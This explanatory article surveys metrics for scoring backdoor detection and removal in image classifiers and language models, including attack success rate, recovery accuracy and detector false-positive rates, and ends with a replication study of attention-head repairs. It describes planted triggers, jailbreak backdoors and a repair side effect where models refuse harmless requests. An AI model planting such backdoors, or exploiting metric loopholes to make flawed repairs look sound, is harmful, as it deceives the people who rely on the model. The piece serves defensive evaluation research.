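# Metrics for scoring backdoor detection and removal

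## What is scored, and the data needed to score it

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when an input carries a certain signal, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so its users have no reason to suspect a backdoor. Some papers call it a "trojan". Defences either repair the model or test it for a backdoor. Researchers judge both kinds with a few metrics, such as how often the trigger still works after a repair or how often a detector raises a false alarm. The meaning of these metrics depends on what the tester counted.

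Most attackers in the research literature plant a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data. An attacker with access to the model can also edit its weights, the numbers that training produces. Many organisations download models or pay others to train them, so they don't see the training data or the training process.

For example, an attacker might put a backdoor in a model that sorts photographs into ten classes. The attacker copies a few hundred training pictures, puts a small yellow square in the corner of each copy and labels all the copies "bird". After training, the model still sorts ordinary photographs correctly, but it labels any photograph containing the yellow square "bird". "Bird" is the target, the output the attacker wants.

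In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built early models of this kind, with triggers that make the model mistake one chosen class for another. For handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the ordinary images. They trained a model for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. For US road signs, they used a yellow square about the size of a sticky note. The backdoored model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. A buyer who tested any of these backdoored models only on clean images would have accepted it.

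In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase and the target a fixed reply. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) defines backdoors in language models by normal responses to clean inputs and attacker-specified responses when the trigger is present. The target doesn't have to be a fixed reply. Some of the models that Reese and colleagues describe answer the user's question correctly and then advertise an invented product, which makes successful attacks harder to count.

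Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, write the attacker's aim as a formula. For a model f, an input x with the correct label y, a trigger r and a target t, the attacker looks for weights that keep this sum small on average:

ℓ(f(x ⊕ r), t) + λ · ℓ(f(x), y)

Here x ⊕ r is the input with the trigger added, ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from the desired output, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about ordinary inputs. The two most common metrics measure how well the attacker has done on each term. Attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target, covers the first term. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary inputs, covers the second. A defender wants to lower ASR and keep clean accuracy unchanged.

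### Repairing a model and detecting a backdoored one

A detector scores how likely a model is to have a backdoor, without changing the model. A repair changes the model, for example by training it further on clean data or by cutting out suspicious neurons. A detector can miss a backdoor, and even when it finds one, detection alone may leave the owner with no choice but to throw away an expensive model. A repair usually lowers accuracy somewhat, even if the model was clean and there was nothing to remove, and the owner can't be sure that it has removed all of the hidden behaviour.

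The tester scores a repair by counting inputs, so a single model is enough. If the model classifies 980 of 1,000 triggered pictures as the target class before the repair and 40 afterwards, the attack success rate (ASR) has fallen from 98% to 4%.

The tester scores a detector on its verdicts about whole models. Each model counts once, however many inputs the detector used, so the tester needs a collection of backdoored and clean models. *EntropyScan* (2026) presents a detector for models that take both images and text. The detector flagged about 97% of the 96 backdoored models tested and none of the 96 clean ones.

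Other detectors flag single inputs. They check what is sent to a running model and try to block prompts or images that carry a trigger. Pang and colleagues call this input filtering and distinguish it from model inspection. They define a filter's true-positive rate (TPR) as the share of triggered inputs it catches, and its false-positive rate (FPR) as the share of clean inputs it flags. Both terms are also used for rates over models, which causes confusion.

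*LoRAScan* (2026) avoids the confusion by using other names. Its filter checks prompts sent to language models that have small add-on sets of weights. It reports an "attack rejection rate" and a "benign pass rate", counted over 495 to 1,000 triggered prompts and as many clean ones per model. A benign pass rate of 98% is an FPR of 2% over inputs. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports "false-positive rates on clean models" of 5.2% to 7.6% for a filter called UNMASK. These are the shares of clean prompts that the filter flagged while running on a clean model, though the name could be misread as the share of clean models flagged. The experimenters set the threshold on 50 clean prompts, aiming for a rate of 5%, and measured the rate on 50 others.

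A detector with a 5% FPR blocks one in twenty ordinary requests if the rate is measured over inputs, and rejects one in twenty clean models if it is measured over models. Converting between the two rates requires a rule for turning flagged inputs into a verdict on the model, and the result can depend heavily on the rule. If an owner rejected a model whenever a filter with a 5% FPR flagged at least one of 100 clean prompts, and the prompts were independent, the owner would reject 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, of all clean models.

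### What an evaluator must hold

The evaluator needs a clean test set of ordinary inputs with known correct answers, none of them used in training. Many defences also use a little clean data, which has to stay out of the test set, or the accuracy after the defence will look better than it is. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, describes access to trusted clean data as a standard assumption in the field.

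The evaluator also needs the same inputs with the trigger added. These should keep their correct labels, because a repaired model that no longer gives the target may still give a wrong answer. Recovery accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the repaired model classifies correctly. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this "robust accuracy" and measures it separately from ASR. Only somebody who knows the trigger can make the triggered set, so testers usually plant the backdoors themselves. The owner of a suspicious model from the internet doesn't know the trigger and so cannot compute an ASR for it.

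Scoring a defence also requires figures for the undefended model. An ASR of 5% after a repair is a large improvement if the ASR was 99% before, but a negligible one if it was 6%. Abad and colleagues found that many papers don't report the attack's success without a defence. Omitting this figure can also make a detector look worse than it is. In Abad and colleagues' own tests, two of the attacks hardly worked on handwritten digits, so there was little for a detector to find.

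Finally, the evaluator needs clean models as controls, to measure a detector's false-positive rate and the damage done by repairing a model that has no backdoor. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a defence that first looks for a backdoor and then removes it raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models. Repairing those 12 lowered their clean accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and by 4.7 in the worst case.

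Running the triggered inputs through a clean model is also useful, because a trigger can lower accuracy without any backdoor. When Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on road signs, the accuracy of their clean model fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because the square hid part of the sign. The accuracy of a backdoored model, which they had trained to give a random wrong label whenever the square was there, fell to 1.3% on the same kind of image. The backdoor caused most of that second drop, but a tester with no clean model for comparison would have attributed all of it to the backdoor.

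The controls have to resemble the backdoored models in everything except the backdoor, or a detector might pick up a difference in training instead. For *EntropyScan*, the experimenters trained each clean model with the same settings as a backdoored partner and changed only the data. A weak clean model that regularly confuses two classes looks much like one with a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that such false positives were a major problem throughout their program, and that the test team therefore tried to keep the accuracy of all its models high.

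### The four outcomes of detection

Each model a detector judges falls into one of four categories. The table covers a Microsoft scanner that searches language models for hidden triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the scanner's results on 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and 13 clean models.

| | Detector flags the model | Detector does not flag it |
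|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | True positive: 36 | False negative: 5 |
| Clean model | False positive: 0 | True negative: 13 |

The top row gives a TPR of 36 / (36 + 5) = 87.8%, and the bottom row gives an FPR of 0 / (0 + 13) = 0%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists a low false-positive rate as one of the aims, and the scanner met it on these models. But with only 13 clean models, one false alarm would have raised the rate to 7.7%.

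Some papers report recall, which is another name for the TPR, and precision, which is the share of flagged models that are backdoored. Here, precision is 36 out of 36.

Detection accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 49 out of 54 here, or 90.7%. Accuracy is a poor measure on its own. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) compares its own detector with an older one, ODSCAN, in eight settings that cover two kinds of attack. ODSCAN flagged nothing in any of them, so its TPR and FPR were both 0%, and its accuracy was 50% because half of the models were clean. If nine in ten of the models had been clean, flagging nothing would have given an accuracy of 90%. A reader therefore needs both the TPR and the FPR. These also depend on the threshold at which the detector flags a model, so many papers add AUROC, which measures how well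 the detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones across all thresholds.

### Where the published numbers come from

Many of the figures in this field come from three venues. One is TrojanZoo, an open software platform for image classifiers. When its paper came out, it included 8 attacks, 14 defences (repairs, model detectors and input filters) and 10 metrics for the defences. In the standard experiments, Pang and colleagues made 10 backdoored models for each attack and setting, and tested each model on 100 pairs of clean and triggered inputs.

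BackdoorBench is larger and also works with image classifiers. Wu and colleagues implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences and report 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four datasets and four model designs. They publish the results on a leaderboard and offer the models for download, so others can run a new defence on the same backdoors.

TrojAI was a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began with detection in 2020 and added repair after an extension in 2022. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds, each with its own models. Teams received some models to practise on and submitted their detectors as software packages. NIST ran these packages without network access on test models that the teams never saw. Because a team could submit about twice a day and could gradually tune its detector to the hidden test set,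 most rounds had a further holdout set to check for this. In total, the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, ranging from tiny networks to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The repair rounds came late and were small, with 24 test models for image classification and 21 for language models.

Hidden test models are a good protection against defences that work only on the examples their designers saw. However, Pang and colleagues, whose own platform is in some ways a rival to TrojAI, point out that outsiders do not know which attack was used to make a TrojAI model, so they cannot tell which attacks a defence handles badly. The attacks are also fixed in advance, so nobody can test a defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

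Outside these venues, researchers choose their own metrics. Abad and colleagues recorded the metrics used in 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. At the AI conferences, about 65% of the defences were reported with an ASR and about 48% with clean accuracy. At the security conferences, the shares were about 80% and 39%. Therefore at least 41% of the defences at security conferences, and at least 17% at AI conferences, had an ASR but no clean accuracy. A low ASR alone is weak evidence that a repair worked, because a ruined model that picked at random among 100 classes would output the target on only about 1% of triggered inputs.

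The gap is probably less serious than it looks, because the survey covers detectors as well as repair methods. A tool that only flags models does not change them, so there is no lost accuracy to report.

The survey also found that most papers do not discuss what the defence does when the model has no backdoor, an omission that does not have the same excuse. It matters because an owner who runs a defence seldom knows whether the model has a backdoor. More authors have addressed this case in recent years, though Abad and colleagues call some of the information vague. They recommend that every paper report clean accuracy with the defence applied to a clean model.

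## Measuring attack success after a repair

Attack success rate (ASR) is the usual measure of whether a repair worked. Two testers can get very different rates from the same image classifier if they include different images or count different outputs as successes. With a model that writes text, they also have to judge whether a reply matches the target.

For a model f, a trigger r and a target class t, the safest definition is:

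ASR = (number of images with y ≠ t and f(x ⊕ r) = t) / (number of images with y ≠ t)

As before, y is the correct label of image x, and x ⊕ r is the image with the trigger added. The condition y ≠ t excludes images that already belong to the target class. Pang and colleagues give a shorter formula, successful trials divided by total trials, which doesn't specify what counts as a trial.

### Images that already belong to the target class

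Suppose the target label is "bird". When a picture of a bird contains the trigger, "bird" is still the correct label, so a model that gives it hasn't shown evidence of a backdoor. If the tester counts such pictures, the ASR can't fall to zero unless the model stops recognising birds.

CIFAR-10, a common collection of small pictures, has 10,000 test images, 1,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker's target class is "bird", and a repair removes the backdoor completely, leaving a model with 92% accuracy in every class, with or without the trigger. The model correctly labels 920 of the 1,000 bird pictures "bird", so if the attack success rate (ASR) is measured over all 10,000 images, correct answers alone make it 9.2%. The model also mislabels 8% of the other 9,000 pictures, or 720. If these errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 80 of them are labeled "bird", which raises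 the ASR to 10%. When the bird pictures are excluded, the ASR is 80 out of 9,000, or 0.9%.

With equal classes, this floor is roughly one divided by the number of classes. Some of the TrojanZoo results appear to include it. Pang and colleagues tried an attack called ESB with a mostly transparent trigger, which hardly works, and measured an ASR of 10.3% with ten classes and 1.0% with a hundred. They also tested adversarial retraining, a repair that trains the model on deliberately disturbed images. After this repair, seven of the eight attacks had an ASR between 9.9% and 10.5% on CIFAR-10. Most likely, the count included target-class images and the repair had removed almost all of the backdoor behaviour. However, the eighth attack ended at 0%, which doesn't fit this explanation.

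In an all-class attack, the trigger shifts every class to a different one, for example each digit to the next digit, so no image already has its target label and none needs to be excluded when calculating ASR. These attacks tend to start from a lower ASR because the model has to recognise the image before it can give the matching wrong answer. If a one-target attack starts at 93.8% and an all-class attack at 74.4%, a repair that brings both down to 5% cuts the first by 88.8 percentage points and the second by 69.4. As shares of the starting rate, the cuts are almost the same, at 95% and 93%.

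The attack's success rate before repair also depends on the trigger. On a ten-class set of larger photographs, Pang and colleagues' version of the patch attack from *BadNets* succeeded 90.0% of the time with a solid patch of 3 by 3 pixels, but only 11.4% with a larger, mostly transparent one. A rate of 11% after a repair would therefore show almost no reduction if the attack had used the transparent patch.

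### The baseline from a clean model

Even with the target class left out, a clean model misclassifies some triggered images as the target. If its accuracy over K classes is a and its errors spread evenly, the share is (1 − a) / (K − 1), which gives the 0.9% in the CIFAR-10 example. Real errors don't spread evenly, since a model confuses cats with dogs more often than with lorries. A trigger can also hide part of the object or resemble something in the target class. Running the same triggered images through a clean model of similar accuracy therefore gives a better baseline. If the clean model has an ASR of 2%, a repaired model at 2% has no measurable attack success left for that trigger, although a backdoor can survive in the weights at a low ASR.

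An ASR well below the baseline is also worth checking. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents MeCa, a method for training a clean model on data that contains doctored examples. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, the resulting models classified between 60% and 74% of clean images correctly, and their ASR was 0.00% for all five attacks. A clean model with that many errors would be expected to label about 3% or 4% of the other classes' images as the target class. Perhaps the new models hardly ever output that class. MeCa first strengthens the backdoor and then trains the new model only on images that the backdoored model gets wrong, which might exclude most genuine pictures of the target class. Clean accuracy for each class would show whether the new models still recognize the target class.

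A repair can also raise the ASR. Pu and colleagues compared MeCa with other defences, including CLP, which removes unusual channels from the network. Against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, CLP raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 51.30% to 78.02%. Clean accuracy fell to 12.75%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. The repaired model may be assigning most images to the target class, with or without the trigger. To check, a tester can run the same images through the model without the trigger and count how many it still assigns to the target class.

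### Recovery accuracy

When a repair stops a triggered stop sign from coming out as "speed limit", the model may now recognise the stop sign, or it may call it "no overtaking". ASR is the same in both cases. Recovery accuracy, which counts only correct answers, separates them. It should leave out the same images as ASR:

Recovery accuracy = (number of images with y ≠ t and f(x ⊕ r) = y) / (number of images with y ≠ t)

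Wu and colleagues point out that ASR and recovery accuracy add up to at most 100%. The remainder is the share of triggered images that the model assigned to some other wrong class.

Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava (2020), in *ConFoc*, argue for reporting accuracy on triggered images because if it is low, an attacker can still cause errors even when a low ASR shows that they can no longer choose the wrong answer. Their defence, ConFoc, retrains the model on copies of clean images in different visual styles so that it learns to rely on shapes. They used it to repair a backdoored traffic-sign model and compared it with plain fine-tuning on clean images and with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the likely trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. The clean data amounted to 10% of the original training set.

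| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.98% | 0.00% | 96.51% |
| Neural Cleanse | 97.21% | 0.00% | 65.35% |
| ConFoc | 97.21% | 0.00% | 96.51% |

The three repairs have nearly the same clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), but after Neural Cleanse, the model still mislabeled about a third of the triggered signs. When Neural Cleanse had less clean data (6.66% of the training set), the repaired model's accuracy on triggered images fell to 54.42%, while the ASR stayed at 0.00%.

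The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, though the test helped Neural Cleanse by using the real trigger when the reconstructed one didn't work as expected. Training lasted a single pass over the data, following the original Neural Cleanse instructions, but the comparison paper describes one pass as too short for this attack. The poor recovery may therefore be due to the short training and not the general approach.

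The same experiment shows why both rates need the same denominator. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava report an ASR of 93.81% and an accuracy on triggered images of 8.37% before any repair. These add up to more than 100%. The test set had ten images from each of 43 classes. The figures fit 394 successes out of 420 images, excluding the target class, and 36 correct answers out of 430, including it. Ten of those 36 would then be target-class signs, for which the attack's target label is also the correct one. Without them, recovery accuracy before the repair is 26 out of 420, or 6.2%.

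Some researchers have used "attack success rate" (ASR) for something closer to the opposite of recovery accuracy. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) cites one paper in which every wrong answer on a manipulated input counts as a success and another in which only the attacker's chosen output counts. The traffic-sign model repaired with Neural Cleanse has an ASR of 34.65% by the first definition and 0.00% by the second.

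Recovery accuracy has an upper limit, which a tester should measure before attributing a shortfall to the repair. In a face-recognition test, Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava used a watermark that covered parts of the face, such as the eyes and lips. After repair with ConFoc, the model's accuracy on these images was above 90% but still lower than on clean images, presumably because the watermark hid features that the model needed.

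Harder datasets also limit recovery accuracy. Wu and colleagues plotted ASR against recovery accuracy for the attack-defence pairs in BackdoorBench, using one model design and poisoning 5% of the training data. The share of triggered images classified as neither the target nor the correct class was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and grew through GTSRB (43 classes of traffic signs) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) to Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They conclude that recovery is harder when there are more classes.

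Ordinary error explains part of this pattern. Without an attack, the same model design correctly classifies 93.65% of test images in CIFAR-10, 98.11% in GTSRB, 70.97% in CIFAR-100 and 57.81% in Tiny ImageNet. Even a perfect repair would therefore leave about 42% of triggered Tiny ImageNet images with some other wrong label. But ordinary error can't explain why the gap is larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, so the number of classes probably matters too.

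Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, give figures that allow a rough correction. They tested ZIP, a defence that uses an image generator to clean each picture before the classifier receives it, against ISSBA, an attack with a nearly invisible trigger. ASR under ZIP was slightly better on CIFAR-100 (0.86%) than on CIFAR-10 (1.42%), but recovery accuracy was only 34.19% on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.30% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean pictures that had gone through ZIP was also much lower on CIFAR-100, at 43.82% compared with 80.49%. Dividing recovery accuracy by clean accuracy under ZIP gives 78% for CIFAR-100 and 87% for CIFAR-10. ZIP did recover less on CIFAR-100, but most of the difference in recovery accuracy comes from lower accuracy on all pictures.

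### Defences that reject inputs

A filter that blocks suspicious inputs leaves the backdoor in the model, so the tester has to decide how to count blocked inputs. Hussain and colleagues define "attack success rate under defense" as the fraction of all triggered inputs, including blocked ones, that get past the filter and produce the target. A blocked input therefore counts as a failed attack.

Suppose filter A blocks 900 of 1,000 triggered images, and 95 of the remaining 100 produce the target output. The attack success rate (ASR) is 95 out of 1,000, or 9.5%. Filter B blocks only 100 of 1,000, and 540 of the remaining 900 produce the target output, so its ASR is 54%. A tester who divided by the unblocked images would get 95% for filter A and 60% for filter B, and would recommend filter B even though it lets through almost six times as many successful attacks. Dividing by the unblocked images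 can therefore rank two filters in the wrong order, although it never understates a filter's ASR.

When the ASR is calculated over all triggered inputs, it can't exceed the share that a filter misses. Pang and colleagues tested STRIP, a filter that blends each incoming image with clean ones and flags it if the prediction hardly changes. They set it to flag 5% of clean images. It caught 99% of the triggered images from an attack called IMC, so the ASR could be at most 1%. It caught only 7% of those from the patch attack in *BadNets*, so the ASR could be as high as 93%.

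When a filter blocks a triggered stop-sign image, the attack fails, but the image still counts against recovery accuracy because the user learns nothing about the sign. A filter that blocked everything would have an ASR of 0%, so a filter's ASR means little without the share of clean inputs it blocks. Li and colleagues criticise defences that merely discard suspicious samples, and prefer to clean the image and classify it. They measure ASR over the cleaned images, so no triggered image is left out of the count.

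### Confidence in the target

Two repaired models with the same ASR can differ in how confidently they predict the target class. Pang and colleagues measure this with "trojan misclassification confidence", the model's average confidence in the target class over the triggered inputs on which the attack succeeded. They consider the attack with the higher confidence stronger when two attacks have the same ASR.

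Fine-pruning, a repair that removes rarely used neurons and then retrains the model, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the *BadNets* attack from 93.3% to 10.4% and the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.60. Adversarial retraining left a similar ASR, 10.1%, but a confidence of 0.84. The lower confidence doesn't necessarily make fine-pruning the better repair, because the remaining "successes" may mostly be images that really belong to the target class. In that case, 0.84 is just the model's normal confidence in a correct answer.

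The average confidence covers only successful attacks, so it can rise as an attack gets weaker. Shrinking and re-enlarging each image before classification lowered the ASR of one attack with a movable trigger from 96.7% to 28.9%, but the average confidence rose from 0.99 to 1.0, probably because the less certain successes dropped out. A tester can avoid this by averaging the model's confidence in the target class over all triggered images.

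### Pass marks

Some papers use an ASR threshold to decide whether a defence worked. Pu and colleagues call a defence successful if the ASR afterwards is below 20%, a rule they take from two earlier papers. Their results on Imagenette show how much the number of successful defences depends on the threshold. The table gives the ASR of three of the defences they tested, in percent. SCAnFT and DBR both look for doctored training images and make the model unlearn them.

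| Attack | No defence | SCAnFT | DBR | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (white square) | 93.70 | 16.34 | 57.62 | 6.09 |
| Blend (faint overlaid picture) | 95.50 | 17.17 | 70.64 | 0.00 |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 86.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 74.24 |
| WaNet (warping) | 45.90 | 12.47 | 7.20 | 48.48 |
| PhysicalBA (logo) | 100.00 | 10.77 | 6.37 | 0.00 |
| **Passes below 20%** | | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
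| **Passes below 10%** | | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With a cutoff of 20% attack success, SCAnFT is clearly the best of the three, but with a cutoff of 10% it is the worst. Neither cutoff is obviously right, because SCAnFT weakens every attack but leaves four of them working more than 10% of the time, while DBR and CLP stop some attacks and barely weaken others.

Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava are much stricter, highlighting as poor any ASR above 1% and any accuracy on triggered images below 90%. They tested nine combinations of attack and amount of clean data. ConFoc kept ASR below 1% in all nine when it classified unaltered inputs, while fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse each did so in seven. All three methods would have passed all nine tests with a 20% threshold, so ConFoc is ahead on ASR because of the stricter threshold.

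A fixed threshold does not adjust for the attack's success rate before the repair or for which images the tester counted. The faint patch that reached only 11.4% in Pang and colleagues' tests would pass the 20% threshold with no defence. With ten equally sized classes, a perfect repair could fail a 10% threshold if the tester included target-class images, because classifying them correctly would count as a successful attack.

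A pass mark on ASR alone also leaves out accuracy, which combined scores such as the defense effectiveness rate (DER) are meant to include. On Tiny ImageNet, DBR reduced the ASR of the *BadNets* attack from 97.95% to 0.00%, which would meet any pass mark, but clean accuracy fell from 37.80% to 0.70%. Random guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5%.

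## Scoring repairs of models that write text

Unlike an image classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels, a language model can refuse a request in thousands of ways. Before calculating an attack success rate (ASR), the tester has to decide which replies count as successful attacks.

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor whose trigger is "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request and whose target is the refusal "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." Suppose that after a repair, the model answers a triggered request for a scrambled-egg recipe with "We are sorry. We cannot help with that." Some scoring rules would count the attack as failed because the wording differs from the target, even though the user still has no recipe.

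### Rules for recognising the target

Yu and colleagues use the strictest rule, exact match. An attack succeeds only if the reply contains the fixed phrase word for word, so the altered refusal counts as a failed attack. The rule is easy to apply and almost never counts an ordinary reply as a successful attack, but tiny differences in the text can change the result. The paper's scoring rule has "cannot" in the target phrase, while its example of a backdoored reply has "can not", and a strict comparison would treat the two as different.

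Metrics can also give credit for partial matches. In *If You Don't Understand It, Don't Use It*, Hernandez (2024) tried to block backdoors in GPT-2, a small early language model, by inserting filters between its layers. Besides exact match, he used the longest matching prefix, which is the number of characters that agree from the start divided by the length of the shorter text. This helps when a reply starts out matching the target and then diverges. The altered refusal differs from the target in its first letter, so it scores 0.

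Hernandez's third measure, edit-distance similarity, compares the whole texts:

Similarity = 1 − L(c, f) / min(length of c, length of f)

Here c is the model's reply, f is the target text, and L is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Changing "I" to "We" takes two edits and happens twice. Changing "am" to "are" takes two more, so L is 6. The target has 36 characters and the altered refusal has 39. The similarity is 1 − 6/36, or 0.83.

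This measure ignores meaning. "I am glad. I can help with that." is eight edits from the target and has 32 characters, so it scores 0.75 although it says the opposite. Long replies can also score below 0, even though Hernandez describes the measure as running from 0 to 1. If a model gives the target refusal in full and then writes another 200 characters, L is 200 and the similarity is 1 − 200/36, or about −4.6. The prefix score for the same reply is 1, the maximum.

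Even unrelated texts share some letters, so edit similarity rarely falls to 0. One of Hernandez's triggers, "Charlie", hardly ever produced its target, with an average exact-match score of 0.002, but its average edit similarity was 0.18. The choice of measure also affects how good a repair looks. For the trigger "Alpha", averaged over his experiments, the filters cut the exact-match score by 46%, from 0.92 to 0.50, but cut edit similarity by only 27%, from 0.98 to 0.72.

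Keyword matching checks for any phrase from a list of typical phrases, instead of one fixed text. It catches the altered refusal if the list includes "sorry", but not if the list has only "I am sorry" and "I cannot".

Keyword matching is especially common in tests of jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. These attacks have no fixed target text, so testers check whether the model refuses. Yu and colleagues and *Probe before You Talk* (2025) count an attack as successful if the reply contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* also define success as a non-refusal.

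If a repair makes the model write gibberish, a refusal backdoor will seem to be gone, but a jailbreak backdoor will seem to work every time, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases. A refusal in unusual words also counts as a successful jailbreak. The list of refusal phrases in *Probe before You Talk* includes "As a language model", so a reply that opened with those words and then gave the harmful instructions would count as a refusal.

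The last option is to have another language model judge each reply. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, count a reply as a successful attack if GPT-3.5 rates it as close enough to the target to be in its "semantic neighborhood". For a classifier, only the target label itself counts, which gives the ordinary ASR.

Some backdoors cause behavior that varies in degree. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers backdoors that slant a model's opinion of a topic, and uses GPT-5-nano as a judge to score how strongly each reply shows the attacker's slant. According to the paper, another judge might give different absolute scores, but the relative trends should be the same. Scores from papers that use different judges are therefore hard to compare.

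| Rule | Result for "We are sorry. We cannot help with that." | Does the attack count as a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No match | No |
| Longest matching prefix | 0 | No |
| Edit-distance similarity | 0.83 | Yes with a cutoff of 0.8, no with 0.9 |
| Keyword match | Depends on the list | Yes if the list includes "sorry" |
| Language model as judge | A refusal | Yes, if the judge reads it correctly |

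### The 2026 replication study

An independent researcher replicated two of Yu and colleagues' repairs in 2026 and found that altered refusals were common. The original experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two fairly small open models. Both repairs act on attention heads, the components that carry information between words. To find the heads behind the backdoor, Yu and colleagues recorded each head's average activity on triggered prompts and copied that average into the model while it processed a clean prompt. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the target refusal.

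The first repair, ablation, sets the output of the top heads to zero. The second adds up the average activity of the top 32 heads to make a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it from the model's internal state at one layer. By exact match, ablating 32 heads lowered Llama's ASR from 100% to 69.5%. Subtracting the vector worked much better, lowering the ASR from 100% to 4.7% on Llama and to 25.0% on Qwen.

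The replication used the original code and the same fixed refusal. The researcher tested both models on 256 prompts that were not in the data used to plant the backdoor, and the exact-match results roughly matched the published ones. The researcher then used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge to sort the replies into four groups. "Good" replies were appropriate and accurate. "Strange" replies answered the question but added something irrelevant or had small typos. "Wrong" replies contained an error, missed the question or ignored an instruction. "Refused" replies included every refusal or excuse.

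With 32 attention heads ablated, 65.2% of Llama's replies contained the exact target phrase, but the judge classed about 99% as refusals. In 58 of the 256 replies, the model wrote a variation on "We are sorry". Exact matching therefore made the repair seem to stop about 30% of attacks, when it stopped about 1%.

For the backdoor vector, the researcher introduced a "behavioural attack success rate" (BASR):

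BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after the repair) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

BASR is 1 minus the share of triggered prompts that the model answers well divided by the share of ordinary prompts that it answers well. Dividing by the ordinary share adjusts for the model's bad answers even without a trigger. Llama gave good answers to 65.63% of ordinary prompts, and to 30.47% of triggered prompts after the repair, so its BASR was 1 − 30.47/65.63, or 53.6%, down from 100% before the repair.

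| Model | Good answers expected | Good answers after repair | BASR after repair | Reduction in BASR | Published reduction in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 65.63% | 30.47% | 53.6% | 46% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.83% | 20.70% | 72.0% | 28% | 75% |

The metric also changed which repair looked best. By exact match, layer 20 was the best place to subtract the vector from Llama. But subtracting it there mostly changed the wording of the refusal, since 69.5% of the replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that.", which exact match didn't count as a refusal. Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals.

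To check the judge, Gemini, the researcher labelled 280 replies by hand and disagreed with it on 24. After reading its reasoning, the researcher decided that Gemini was wrong in 13 cases and the human label in 11, which gives accuracies of 95.4% for Gemini and 96.1% for the human. Both figures are probably a little too high, because one person settled the disagreements having seen Gemini's reasoning, and nobody rechecked the replies on which both agreed.

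Errors at that rate couldn't explain the main result. Even if every mistake had turned a good answer into a bad one, Llama's share of good answers after the repair would have been about 35% instead of 30%. The reduction in BASR would then have been about 53%, still far below 95%.

BASR counts every lost good answer as a success for the attacker, including answers that the repair spoiled. A model that wrote nonsense in reply to every triggered prompt would have a BASR of 100%, even though it no longer gave the attacker's refusal. BASR is closer to recovery accuracy divided by clean accuracy than to ASR, so a tester should also report the share of refusals. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) similarly reports ASR alongside "poisoned utility", the quality of replies to triggered inputs, for models that handle both images and text.

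The replication also tested prompts without the trigger. Ablation made both models perform worse on these prompts and start refusing harmless requests. On Qwen, the damage began with only two heads ablated, before the repair had much effect on the backdoor. These refusals cast some doubt on another of Yu and colleagues' results, that ablating 32 heads lowered the ASR of a jailbreak backdoor in Llama from 75.8% to 3.5%. A model that refuses more requests of all kinds would also have a lower ASR under the jailbreak rule.

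The study is small, with one author, two small models and one backdoor with a fixed reply. The researcher thinks the damage to ordinary replies might not carry over to larger models. Exact match probably also overstates a repair more when the target is a refusal, which has many natural paraphrases, than when it is a web address or a line of code, which has few. Yu, Zhou and colleagues later presented the original work at the ICML conference under the title *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, and the abstract still describes the repairs only by their ASR.

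### How often a clean model gives the target

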